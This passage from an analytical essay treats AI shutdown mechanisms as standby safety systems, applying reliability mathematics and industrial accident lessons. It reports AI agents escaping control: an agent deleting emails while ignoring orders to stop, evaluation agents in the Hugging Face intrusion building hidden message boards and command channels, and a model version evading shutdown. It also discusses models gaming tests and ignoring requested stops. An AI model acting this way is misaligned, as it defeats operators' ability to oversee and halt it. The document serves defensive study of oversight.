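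The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes faults in both pods. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires falsely indicated that the rig's power and communications had failed. The pod therefore kept monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, which drained a battery it needed in an emergency. That battery was dead before the day of the accident. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a valve so that its two coils worked against each other. This should have kept the valve shut, but another battery had probably failed too, leaving one coil free to open it.

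So the emergency system probably did fire, because two faults cancelled each other out. The well stayed open because the pipe had buckled and moved off-centre, and the blades punctured it without cutting it through. The pods' faults therefore did not cause the blowout, but they show how badly a safety system can deteriorate while it appears ready for use. The blue pod's battery ran down while the system stood by, but the yellow pod's valve was probably miswired during a rebuild on the rig. The rig owner's own instructions for such a rebuild included a test that would have revealed the miswiring.

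US rules required the rig's crew to test the blowout preventer's main parts weekly, but the crew could close the blades with low pressure in these tests. The emergency system used high pressure through a separate valve, which was the miswired one, and the rules did not require anyone to test it. After the accident, an industry standard called for a test of the whole emergency system. The Board points out that such a test would pass if either pod worked. Each pod contained two electronic modules, so the test could pass even if three of the four modules had failed. The manufacturer's factory test triggers each module separately and would have caught the wiring faults.

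The regulator had commissioned a study in 2003, which found that operators had no way to check such systems, so the "only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed". A test can also hide a fault. The Board had investigated a 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City, where technicians had tested a high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float had a defect that probably kept the alarm from sounding when liquid rose around it, and testing with the rod concealed the defect.

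### The system changes around the switch

A shutdown mechanism can also fail when nothing in it is broken, because the system it controls has changed. During most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used a wider pipe that the blowout preventer could not reliably cut. They had a manual two-step procedure for this, but two of the emergency systems could not carry it out. If a blowout had happened during those weeks, the blades might have closed as designed without sealing the well.

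AI systems change more often than drilling equipment. A company opens its service in a new region, but the shutdown script doesn't list the servers there. An engineer gives an agent a second set of credentials, but the revocation procedure covers only the original ones. Another engineer lets the agent start agents of its own, or restores a saved copy on a different machine. These are routine changes, and the people making them may not know that the shutdown mechanism depends on a list they should have updated.

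Surveys suggest that such lists are often incomplete, and an operator cannot plan to stop a system without knowing that it exists. The 2026 *CISO AI Risk Report*, by Cybersecurity Insiders and the security company Saviynt, found that 75 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved AI tools running in production. It also found that 86 per cent did not enforce access policies for AI identities, and only 5 per cent felt confident that they could contain a compromised agent. Kelly's *AI Agent Kill Switches* relays these figures on the blog of a company that sells controls for agents. Saviynt also sells such products, and confidence is a poor measure of what would happen in an emergency, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

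Agents can extend a system beyond what its shutdown mechanism covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days of the July 2026 intrusion. The intruding agents built a command channel out of public text-sharing and file-drop sites, which let them continue their work across short sessions. Even a complete list of OpenAI's servers from the start of the test would not have included those sites, so a shutdown that covered only the listed servers could have left instructions there for another agent to pick up.

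These cases document the change in AI systems, but none documents a shutdown mechanism that once worked and later failed because of it. The link from change to failure is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since a script cannot shut down a server it does not list.

### The switch comes to depend on what it must stop

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to measure the spare capacity of the company's backbone, the network that joins its data centres. The command accidentally disconnected all of the data centres. Facebook had an audit tool that was supposed to stop commands like this, but a latent bug kept it from doing so, and the company found the bug when it needed the tool (Facebook, 2021).

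The outage then spread through an automatic safeguard. Facebook's smaller sites answer DNS queries, which other computers use to look up internet addresses. When those sites lost contact with the data centres, they withdrew the announcements that other networks use to reach them. Communications of the ACM quotes the company's explanation that the DNS servers were still working but unreachable. Withdrawing makes sense when one site has a broken connection, because users can go to another, but that day every site lost its connection at once and all of them withdrew.

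Engineers would normally have fixed the network remotely. Facebook also had out-of-band access, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main network is down. Both were down, according to the company's account, which is quoted in *FB Outage AAR I*, a post on a mailing list about network outages. Engineers had to go to the data centres, where the company had deliberately made the hardware and routers hard to modify. The post also objects to the word "bug" and argues that the company overlooked something in its process. Outsiders cannot settle this because Facebook has not disclosed the command or the bug. BTW Media notes that the company's account is first-hand but not an independent investigation.

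Facebook's engineers needed to restart a system, so the outage is evidence about control in general rather than shutdown. But a shutdown controller can also come to depend on the system it is meant to stop. A team may build one with its own login and network connection. If the company later moves all logins to a single service for convenience and lets an AI agent manage that service, staff will have to log in through the agent to stop it. Each change is reasonable, and the controller will pass its tests as long as the agent lets staff log in.

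People can become dependent on the system as well. If on-call engineers use their company's AI model to read logs and write commands, cutting off the model also removes the tool they use to check whether the stop worked. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intrusion. If a company's defences ran on the same model service as its misbehaving agents, it could not cut off the agents' access to that service without also disabling the defences.

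In a small incident in February 2026, an AI agent deleted its user's emails in bulk while ignoring her repeated instructions to stop, as Fortune (2026) recounts. The user, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, wrote in a post that The Canary reproduces that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. From her phone she could only request a stop, which relied on the misbehaving agent to comply. To enforce one, she had to reach the computer.

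Nothing in her account suggests that the phone had ever given her an enforced stop, so the control was missing rather than decayed. The Hugging Face intrusion was largely similar, since the company running the agents learned only afterwards that they were its own. Public reports from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that AI operators lack good stops than that good stops deteriorate. This is partly because the systems are new. Salem's breakers had gone years without preventive maintenance, and few companies have run AI agents for that long.

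### Contact lists and authority lapse

A working control is useless if nobody authorised to use it can be found. The changes in staff and procedure that make a control unusable don't produce an error message. By the next emergency, the payment company's contact at the bank may have changed jobs, or the bank may have changed how it cancels payments. Someone with the authority to stop an agent may leave without handing over that authority, or a reorganisation may split it between two departments that each expect the other to act.

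Salem offers a close parallel in its paperwork. Staff used an equipment list to determine which work needed a quality check, and the breakers were missing from it. The plant also had not incorporated the manufacturer's latest recommendations into its maintenance. The omission from the list could matter even if whoever compiled it did nothing wrong with the breakers themselves.

For AI systems, this cause is still an inference. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, so its current arrangements have had little time to go out of date. Under its rules, staff must pause an activity unless responders clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. If the rota is outdated and the page goes to someone who has left, nobody clears the alert, so staff must still pause the activity. But whoever carries out the pause needs a current account and permission to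 act.

### Stopping becomes too costly to choose

A shutdown mechanism can also lose its value while every part of it still works. When a company first installs an AI system, employees can do without it for a day. After some years, the company may have built its billing, customer service and stock control around the system and retired the older software, so that shutting down the AI would also shut down the business.

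Suppose an agent might be causing $10 million of damage and stopping it costs $100,000. A manager who weighs only these two sums should stop it if the chance of damage exceeds 1 per cent. If growing reliance on the agent raises the cost of stopping it to $2 million, the same manager should wait until the chance exceeds 20 per cent. The alert, the control and the possible damage are unchanged, yet the agent may run for hours longer while people look for better evidence. The manager may be right to wait, but the delay follows from the company's earlier decision to let the cost of stopping rise without providing a degraded mode to lower it.

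The evidence for this in AI is thin. Fable 5 was withdrawn three days after its release, when customers had hardly begun to rely on it and Anthropic's other models were still available. Its shutdown within hours is weak evidence that a provider could do the same with a model companies have used for years. Refineries and power stations are a better comparison because everyone there knows what an unnecessary shutdown costs. But that cost rarely multiplies within a year or two, as it could with AI, because giving an agent another task takes little effort and no construction.

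Reliance also makes the other causes worse. A full test of the stop interrupts the service, so it becomes more expensive as the company relies more on the system. Managers then have a reason to postpone the test or replace it with a partial test that leaves the service running. Meanwhile, engineers keep adding servers, credentials and agents that the stop must cover. As reliance grows, the company therefore has less evidence that the stop works, while a failed stop would do more damage.

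## How often and how thoroughly to test

When a company postpones a test of its shutdown mechanism, any latent fault can stay hidden longer, and the company usually hasn't calculated the risk. Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants do calculate it. Their discipline, functional safety, has an international standard, IEC 61508, and a central measure, the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a standby mechanism does not work when needed. They keep this probability low with proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal latent faults so that staff can repair them. A related standard, quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, requires process plant operators to derive the frequency of these tests from the probability of failure on demand.

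### The average chance of failure

Suppose that hidden faults arise at random at a steady rate, λ, and that any one of them disables the stop. At the end of every interval T, staff run a complete test and repair whatever it reveals. Right after a test, the stop works. After a further time t, the chance that a fault has arisen is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance of failure therefore climbs in almost a straight line from zero to about λT, drops back to zero at the next test and starts climbing again. An emergency can come at any point in the interval, so what matters is the average height of that line:

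average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derive this result in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. They also interpret it as the average share of time during which the mechanism is out of action. A value of 1 per cent means that for about 88 hours a year, pressing the button would do nothing.

Take a stop that develops one disabling fault every five years on average, so that λ is 0.2 a year. With a complete test every month, it fails on about 0.8 per cent of demands. With a yearly test the figure is about 9 per cent. If nobody tests it for five years, it averages 37 per cent over the period and reaches 63 per cent by the end. (The simple formula would give 50 per cent for the average, because the straight line overstates the risk once λT is no longer small.)

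An operator can also choose a target failure rate and calculate how often to test. To keep this stop's chance of failing on demand below 1 per cent, the company has to test it at least once every five weeks or so. IEC 61508 grades rarely used safety functions into four levels. Judged by failure rate alone, a function that fails on between 1 and 10 per cent of demands reaches only the lowest level. Monthly testing would put the stop in the second-lowest level, and yearly testing would leave it near the bottom of the lowest.

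The calculation so far covers a single component, but a shutdown path has several in a row. Lundteigen and Rausand divide a plant's safety function into sensors, a logic unit and valves. If each rarely fails and they fail independently, the chance that the whole function fails is roughly the sum of their individual chances. The same holds for an AI system. If monitoring misses one emergency in ten, nobody with authority answers the page in one case out of twenty, and the control itself fails 0.8 per cent of the time, the path fails about 15 per cent of the time. Testing the control weekly instead of monthly would barely change that total, so the company should put the effort into improving monitoring.

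### Test coverage

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, say a complete test assumes that test conditions match those of a real demand, that the test reveals every dangerous fault and introduces none, and that repair makes the mechanism as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic but sometimes close enough. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every fault "overly optimistic" for many uses, because creating a real upset in a plant is often impractical or dangerous.

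Engineers therefore estimate test coverage, the share of possible dangerous faults that a test would reveal. The remaining faults stay hidden until a more thorough test, an overhaul or an emergency reveals them. The average becomes roughly cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2, where c is the coverage, T is the interval between ordinary tests and L is the much longer interval between overhauls. The second term does not contain T, so running the ordinary test more often cannot reduce it.

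The payment company can estimate its test's coverage by listing the ways its coordinated shutdown could fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of disabling faults are expired keys or broken commands, 30 per cent are servers missing from the controller's record, and 10 per cent appear only when the controller has to stop everything at once. The company's monthly test, in which an engineer uses the controller to stop one agent, detects only the expired keys and broken commands, so its coverage is 60 per cent.

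The table applies this to a stop that develops one fault every five years, with averages taken over five years. A fault that the ordinary test misses remains for the rest of the five years unless a complete test finds it.

| Testing | Average chance that the stop fails |
|---|---|
| No tests | 37% |
| Complete test every year | 9% |
| Complete test every month | 0.8% |
| Monthly test that reveals 60% of faults | 18% |
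| Weekly test that reveals 60% of faults | 18% |
| Monthly test that reveals 95% of faults | 3% |
| Monthly test that reveals 60% of faults, and a complete test every year | 4% |

Going from monthly to weekly tests lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point, because nearly all of the risk comes from faults that the test cannot reveal. Widening the test helps far more. If the company also compared the controller's record each month with its cloud provider's list of running machines, it would find the servers missing from the record. A trial on a copy of the system, under load, might reveal half of the faults that appear only in a full stop. Together these additions would raise coverage to 95 per cent and lower the risk to about 3 per cent.

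Merten (2025), in the automation magazine article *Safety*, says that engineers often misunderstand or overlook coverage. It is also the least certain number in the calculation. Rausand and Lundteigen warn that no formula can make up for an unrealistic estimate of it. They weight each type of fault by how often it occurs, then assess how likely the test is to expose it and how far anyone can trust the result. For valves, the weights can come from handbooks of failure records. AI operators have no comparable public record, so their weights are guesses, and any fault that nobody thought of is missing from the list.

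### Partial tests, simulated tests and live stops

Process plants face the problem of disruptive stops too. A shutdown valve stays open during normal operation, and closing it fully often means halting the plant, which costs money and adds risk during the shutdown and restart. Plants therefore use a partial stroke test, in which the valve closes by perhaps 10 to 20 per cent and opens again. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that this is enough movement to reveal a stuck valve without disturbing production. The test does not show that the valve would close completely.

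The software equivalent is to stop one agent out of a hundred. This tests the command, the permissions and the check afterwards, but it cannot reveal whether the controller times out when stopping all hundred or whether some agents are missing from its record.

A simulated test covers the whole stop, but on a copy of the system or with a false alarm and the final command disconnected. Engineers can then rehearse events that would be too dangerous to create for real, such as an agent that keeps starting new agents. However, a test on a copy can miss faults in the real system. The copy has its own keys, which may be valid when the real ones have expired. It is also built from the same documentation as the controller's record, so a server missing from one may be missing from the other. A copy of the payment company's system would also include a simulated bank, which would cancel payments the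 way the company believed the real bank did.

Only a full live stop uses the real keys, servers and load. It still differs from an emergency, because the company will have picked a quiet hour, warned the bank and made sure the right people were at their desks, and the agents will be behaving normally. The company will also wrongly record a success if a forgotten records agent keeps running and nobody looks for it.

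Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish two uses of partial tests. A plant can add them to its existing schedule of full tests, which makes it safer, or use them to justify fewer full tests, which saves money and leaves the risk unchanged. In the table, adding a yearly full test to the monthly partial one reduces the risk from 18 to 4 per cent. If a company drops the yearly test because the monthly results are clean, the risk returns to 18 per cent, and the monthly results don't show the increase.

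### Two switches and one cause

Installing a second stop switch also reduces the risk. Suppose the payment company has two switches, either of which can halt its agents. Each develops a fault once every five years on average, and the company tests both completely every month. If the faults are independent, the chance that both switches are out of action at a given moment averages (λT)²/3, or about 1 in 11,000, compared with 1 in 120 for one switch.

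Real faults are seldom independent. The usual correction is to assume that a fraction β of each switch's faults comes from a cause that disables both at once. These shared faults act like a third component in series with the pair and add βλT/2 to its probability of failing on demand. If one fault in ten has a shared cause, the pair fails about once in 1,100 demands, ten times as often as it would if all faults were independent, and shared faults account for over 90 per cent of those failures. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a similar example with three sensors, at least two of which must work. With a tenth of the faults shared, about 87 per cent of the risk comes from shared causes.

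A third identical switch would hardly reduce the risk, because it lowers only the small chance that the switches all fail independently, not the larger chance that they fail from a shared cause. Halving the fraction of failures that have a shared cause cuts the risk by almost half. At Salem, the shared cause was poor maintenance. In a software stop, it might be a login service that both controls depend on, or an engineer who maintains both and misunderstands them in the same way.

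Testing the two switches on different days also limits how long a shared fault can last. If staff test both on the first of the month, a fault that affects both can last a month. If they test one on the first and the other on the fifteenth, either test can reveal the fault, so it lasts about two weeks at most, provided that whoever finds it in one switch also checks the other.

Someone also has to decide what happens during a repair. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the risk for a pair of components that plant staff test once a year and take a month to repair. If staff disconnect both components while repairing one, the chance of being unprotected during repairs is more than fifty times the chance of a hidden double failure. If they isolate only the faulty one, the two risks are about equal. Stopping the plant during the repair removes the repair risk. The payment company's equivalent is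 a degraded mode that holds all payments for a clerk until the stop works again. The company should also review the period before a failed test, because a fault found in a single switch has been there for half the test interval on average, and the agents ran without a working switch during that time.

### When testing does harm

If frequent tests cost nothing, a company would test constantly. But many tests take the stop out of service while they run. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, add this to the calculation. If each test disables the mechanism for a time τ, the mechanism is unavailable for a share of time of about

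λT/2 + τ/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives a best interval of √(2τ/λ). For a stop with one fault every five years and a test that disables it for two hours, that is about 17 days. The stop is then unavailable just under 1 per cent of the time, half of it because of hidden faults and half because of tests. Daily testing would raise that to about 8 per cent, nearly all of it caused by the tests.

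The test interval does not need to be exactly 17 days. Lofgren and colleagues show that the curve is flat near its lowest point. Any interval between about 11 and 27 days keeps unavailability within 10 per cent of the minimum. This helps AI operators, who do not know their fault rate. If the true rate were four times what they assumed, the best interval would only halve.

Shortening the time that the stop is disabled helps more. With an automated test that blocks the stop for two minutes, the best interval between tests drops to just over two days. The same report allows for an override, which breaks off the test so that the stop can be used if an emergency arises during it. If the override works nine times out of ten, only a tenth of the test time counts as time without a working stop, and the best interval for the two-hour test falls to between five and six days.

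A test can also leave the mechanism disabled. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, valves on the emergency feedwater lines, part of a backup cooling system, were shut when the plant needed them open. The usual explanation is that staff had closed them for a test two days earlier and not reopened them, though investigators could not exclude other possibilities. Operators told the President's Commission on the accident that a tag on the control panel had covered the indicator light for one of the valves. The Commission also found that nobody systematically checked the valves' positions when shifts changed. Operators opened the valves after about eight minutes, and a different valve, which had stuck open, led to the core damage.

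Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list several ways testing can go wrong. Staff may introduce a defect that causes a failure later, reconnect a component wrongly, or test the wrong component. When testing a software stop, an engineer might silence the alerts and forget to turn them back on, leave a watchdog disabled, or restore an agent's access with broader permissions than it had before.

Changing the interval does not solve this. Suppose one test in a hundred leaves the stop broken, and the next test reveals the mistake. The stop is then out of action for an extra 1 per cent of the time, however long the interval is. In the example above, that roughly doubles the total time out of action. It helps to follow every test with a quick second check that everything is back in place, preferably by someone who did not run the test. *Human error considerations in determining the optimum test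 interval for periodically inspected standby systems* models this mistake together with the opposite one, in which an inspector passes a broken system.

*Nuclear plant reliability analysis* notes that frequent tests may also wear equipment out, and exercising Salem's breakers weekly may have done so. Software doesn't wear out mechanically, but a live stop can interrupt it while it is writing a record, and enough such stops will eventually corrupt data. In a reactor, a test can set off an unnecessary shutdown. Cho and Jiang, in *Determination of the Optimal Surveillance Test Interval for Shutdown System Number 1*, therefore study how the test interval affects the chance that a Canadian-designed reactor's shutdown system is unavailable and the chance that it trips unnecessarily.

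The formula for the best interval can take money into account if lost time is expressed as a cost. Suppose a live stop costs the payment company $5,000 in delayed work, the company expects one emergency every two years, and a failed stop in an emergency would cost $1 million. With one hidden fault every five years, the interval with the lowest total cost is just under four months. If the company's reliance on its agents grows until a live stop costs $50,000, the best interval lengthens to a year. A manager who tests less often as reliance grows is therefore not necessarily being careless. But reliance usually raises the cost of a failed stop too, and if that also grows tenfold, the best interval returns to just under four months. Managers see the cost of a live stop every time they schedule a test, but they see the cost of a failed stop only after a disaster.

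### What a clean record proves

After two years of monthly tests without a failure, the payment company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its stop fails less than about 12 per cent of the time. If the stop fails with probability p in each test, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure. To claim a figure below 1 per cent, the company needs 300 clean tests, which would take 25 years at one a month.

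Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as simple and, for large n, very accurate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report operations without complications and might mistake a short run of luck for proof of safety.

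A clean test record is weak evidence of reliability because a mediocre mechanism can produce one too. A stop that averages one fault every five years has more than a one-in-three chance of passing every monthly test for five years. Lundteigen and Rausand make the same point with a much more reliable component, which would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before one found a fault.

The company could get to 300 sooner by testing more often, and with an automated test every night it would take ten months. It could also run 300 tests in an afternoon, but it would learn little more than from a single test, because a key valid at two o'clock is almost certainly valid at three. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, requires that the trials be independent and that the probability stay constant. A firm with a hundred separate installations could pool their results and finish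 in three months, provided the installations are alike. If they all use the same login service, though, a hundred successes on one day should count as closer to one success than to a hundred.

The bound also applies only to what the test exercises. Three hundred clean stops of a single agent support a claim only about stopping a single agent. None of those tests would have revealed the hidden 40 per cent of faults in the coverage example.

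### Whether the model fits AI

Engineers developed these formulas for valves, relays and breakers. A valve corrodes at roughly the same rate from year to year, regardless of when it will be needed. Each assumption behind the formulas needs checking for AI systems.

Whether the λT/2 formula applies depends partly on how often people use the stop. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British regulator HSE, limits the formula to mechanisms that face at most one demand a year and at most twice as many demands as tests. A power cut to a whole data centre fits those limits, but a stop that people use on some agent every week does not. Each real use of such a stop also works as a test, and Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* derives an average that takes the rate of real demands into account. The operator learns about many faults quickly this way, but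 discovers some of them during an emergency.

The formula also depends on time, whereas faults in a software stop mostly follow changes. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats software as having a fixed chance of failing on each demand, however long it has been in service, and regards the average probability of failure as a measure mainly for hardware. A shutdown controller needs the fixed chance to describe mistakes in its code and the average to describe faults that arise later. If each change to the system has a 1 in 200 chance of breaking the stop, and the company makes 40 changes a year, it will introduce one fault every five years on average, and twice as many if it makes changes twice as often. It makes more sense to test after every change that could affect the stop, and to schedule tests by date for things that expire.

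Changes also make old results less useful, because the rule of three assumes a constant probability. Which results still count depends on what changed. Replacing the model inside the payment agent does not affect a circuit breaker in the server room, so earlier tests of that breaker still count. The replacement may affect whether revoking credentials works, if the new version has learned to work through a different account. A requested stop depends on the model's own response, so the count restarts from zero with each new model. A company that changed models every few months and ran one live test a week would never come near 300 tests of a requested stop on the same model.

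Emergencies and faults may share a cause, but the formula multiplies the chance of a broken stop by the chance of an emergency as though they were independent. Suppose a stop is broken 1 per cent of the time, and one emergency in ten follows a faulty update that makes the agents misbehave and, half the time, also breaks the stop. The stop then fails in about 6 per cent of emergencies, even though a test on a random day would find it broken only 1 per cent of the time. In Facebook's 2021 outage, the failure that engineers had to repair had also cut off their access to the equipment. An attacker who takes over an agent makes the two even more likely to coincide, because disabling the stop is an obvious first step.

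The last assumption is that the system does nothing to affect whether its own stop works. Unlike a valve, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from an emergency, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. An agent with enough access could also find a way around the stop, and would then use it whenever it had reason to, rather than failing at random once in a hundred times. A record of 300 clean tests would put no upper limit on the probability of this, because the behaviour would appear only in circumstances that the tests left out.

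Most of the mathematics still applies to an enforced stop. Keys expire, lists go out of date and breakers stick whatever the model is like, so it makes sense to estimate a fault rate, work on coverage, look for shared causes and choose an interval. The results hold only while the agent cannot alter the stop or the record it depends on. That separation needs its own test, in which someone with the agent's permissions tries to disable the controller. If they succeed, the company has found a weakness to fix, but a failed attempt shows only that this person could not do it with those permissions, and that result cannot sensibly be turned into a percentage.

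Hardly any of this applies to a requested stop. Models don't stop complying at a steady rate, and nobody can list all the ways in which a model might refuse, so test coverage can't be calculated. Redundancy does not help either, because two agents that run on the same model share nearly every reason to ignore an instruction. That puts β, the fraction of failures they have in common, close to one. Failed tests are still informative, since a single refusal proves that the model can refuse, but a long run of compliance proves little about whether it will comply when it matters.

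A company can still use a requested stop if it leaves the request out when calculating the probability of failure on demand. The controller could ask the payment agent to halt, give it 30 seconds to finish the record it is writing, and then end its process regardless. The records are cleaner if the agent complies. If it ignores the request, the shutdown happens 30 seconds later than it could have, but the probability of failure on demand is still that of the enforced stop alone.

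## Whether people stay able to stop the system

An enforced stop can pass every technical test and still go unused in an emergency. People control a shutdown only if they have the authority to order it, enough understanding to know when to order it, and time to act before the harm is done. Perez similarly distinguishes the power to stop a system, the evidence that justifies using that power, and whose knowledge counts. Any of the three conditions can fail while the others hold. The payment company's clerk might recognise the forged bank details but need a manager's approval to halt the agent, or have the approval but think the details are genuine. The clerk might also have approval and recognise the forgery, but only at 4:59, a minute before the bank pays, when there is too little time to act.

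An organisation can easily grant people the authority to stop a system, but they may not use it. When a man was trapped on an escalator at Davis station in February 2026, every rider had the authority to stop it, and they had more than twenty minutes to do so. Two riders briefly pulled at the man and moved on, according to press reports that Perez cites, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. It is unclear why no one pressed the marked stop button. Riders may not have noticed it, or may have thought it was for staff. Stopping an escalator unnecessarily can also injure people on it, so a rider who knows this has a reason to hesitate.

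An engineer with formal authority to halt an AI service may still hesitate, because a mistaken halt could cost the company a day's revenue. Formal authority is of little use unless the people who hold it know they have it and expect the company to support them after a reasonable mistake.

### How people lose practice

Understanding fades when people stop doing the work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Watching gives them little practice, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.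 Someone woken at night by an alarm has no such preparation. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, and that their successors won't have those skills.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pools 189 results from 53 articles on how skills fade without practice. Less than a day after training, performance had fallen by 0.1 standard deviations. After more than a year without practice it had fallen by 1.4, which puts the average person below about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. Mental tasks suffered more than physical ones, and stopping an AI agent is almost entirely a mental task. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference between mental and physical skills when they tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could mostly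 still read the instruments and steer by hand, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

Some evidence also comes from work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Without the AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

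People can also keep a skill but fail to use it because they trust the automation, which researchers call automation complacency. In a simulated flying task by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), people with an automated aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to mention, although their instruments showed those events. People without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. A review of mostly medical studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) found a smaller effect, estimating that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

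Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers classified 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

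In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reports that experienced users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They may have replaced routine approval with closer attention to when they needed to intervene. The figures do not show how often users missed something dangerous. The findings also may not apply to shutdown teams, who see emergencies far less often than coders see an agent's ordinary mistakes.

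### One real alarm in a hundred

Even an attentive expert will struggle if almost every alarm is false. Suppose that one session in 100,000 on an AI service is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous sessions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In ten million sessions, the monitor will flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

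A perfect detection rate would add only one real alarm to the 99. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the monitor flagged only 0.01 per cent of harmless sessions, about 9 per cent of its alarms would be real. At 0.001 per cent, about half would be real.

If the service handles a million sessions a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours a day, enough work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Each person would check 48 alarms per shift and see a real one about every two days. Someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99 times out of 100. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants in an experiment responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. At least a quarter of the alarms in that experiment were real, so the pattern may not hold exactly at one in 100. If it did, responders would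 act on one alarm in 100, and that alarm would probably be false.

Companies can filter alarms before they reach a person. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor that works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. If the later stages kept 95 per cent of the real alarms in the example and discarded 99 per cent of the false ones, about 94 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to take seriously. This assumes that the later stages can recognise the attacks the first stage flagged. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

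A detection rate of 99 per cent is also optimistic. Axios reports that when Anthropic's monitoring was tested ten times on 40 simulated attacks, it never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. A company can usually catch more attacks by making its monitor more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. Mistaken stops interrupt useful work, and in some theoretical models they also weaken an AI system's incentive to defer to people.

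### Hugging Face: three weeks from the first alert to the stop

OpenAI's staff received genuine alarms weeks before they stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did not cover OpenAI's investigation and remediation, so the dates in the table come from the company's own technical report. Times are in UTC.

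| Date in 2026 | What staff detected or learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation were scanning the internal network and using a software store as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5–7 July | The software store had gone down, and someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations |
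| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 showed unusual account activity linked to the store | Began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and cut network access |
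| 23–25 July | The investigation continued | Reported that all work with the model family had stopped, locked away the models, then ended all related training and use |
| 29 July | Another version from the same family had escaped the earlier shutdown | Shut it down |

On 27 June, the staff had time to act and had already traced the activity to the evaluation, but they evidently did not understand how serious it was. The agents' task was to find and exploit security weaknesses, so an alarm about hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. When the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff fixed the weakness they had found and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

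Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Responders had already found agents using the store as a message board in June, although hindsight makes the signals look clearer than they were. After staff rebuilt the store, agents set up a new board there on 8 July and used it to coordinate the attack.

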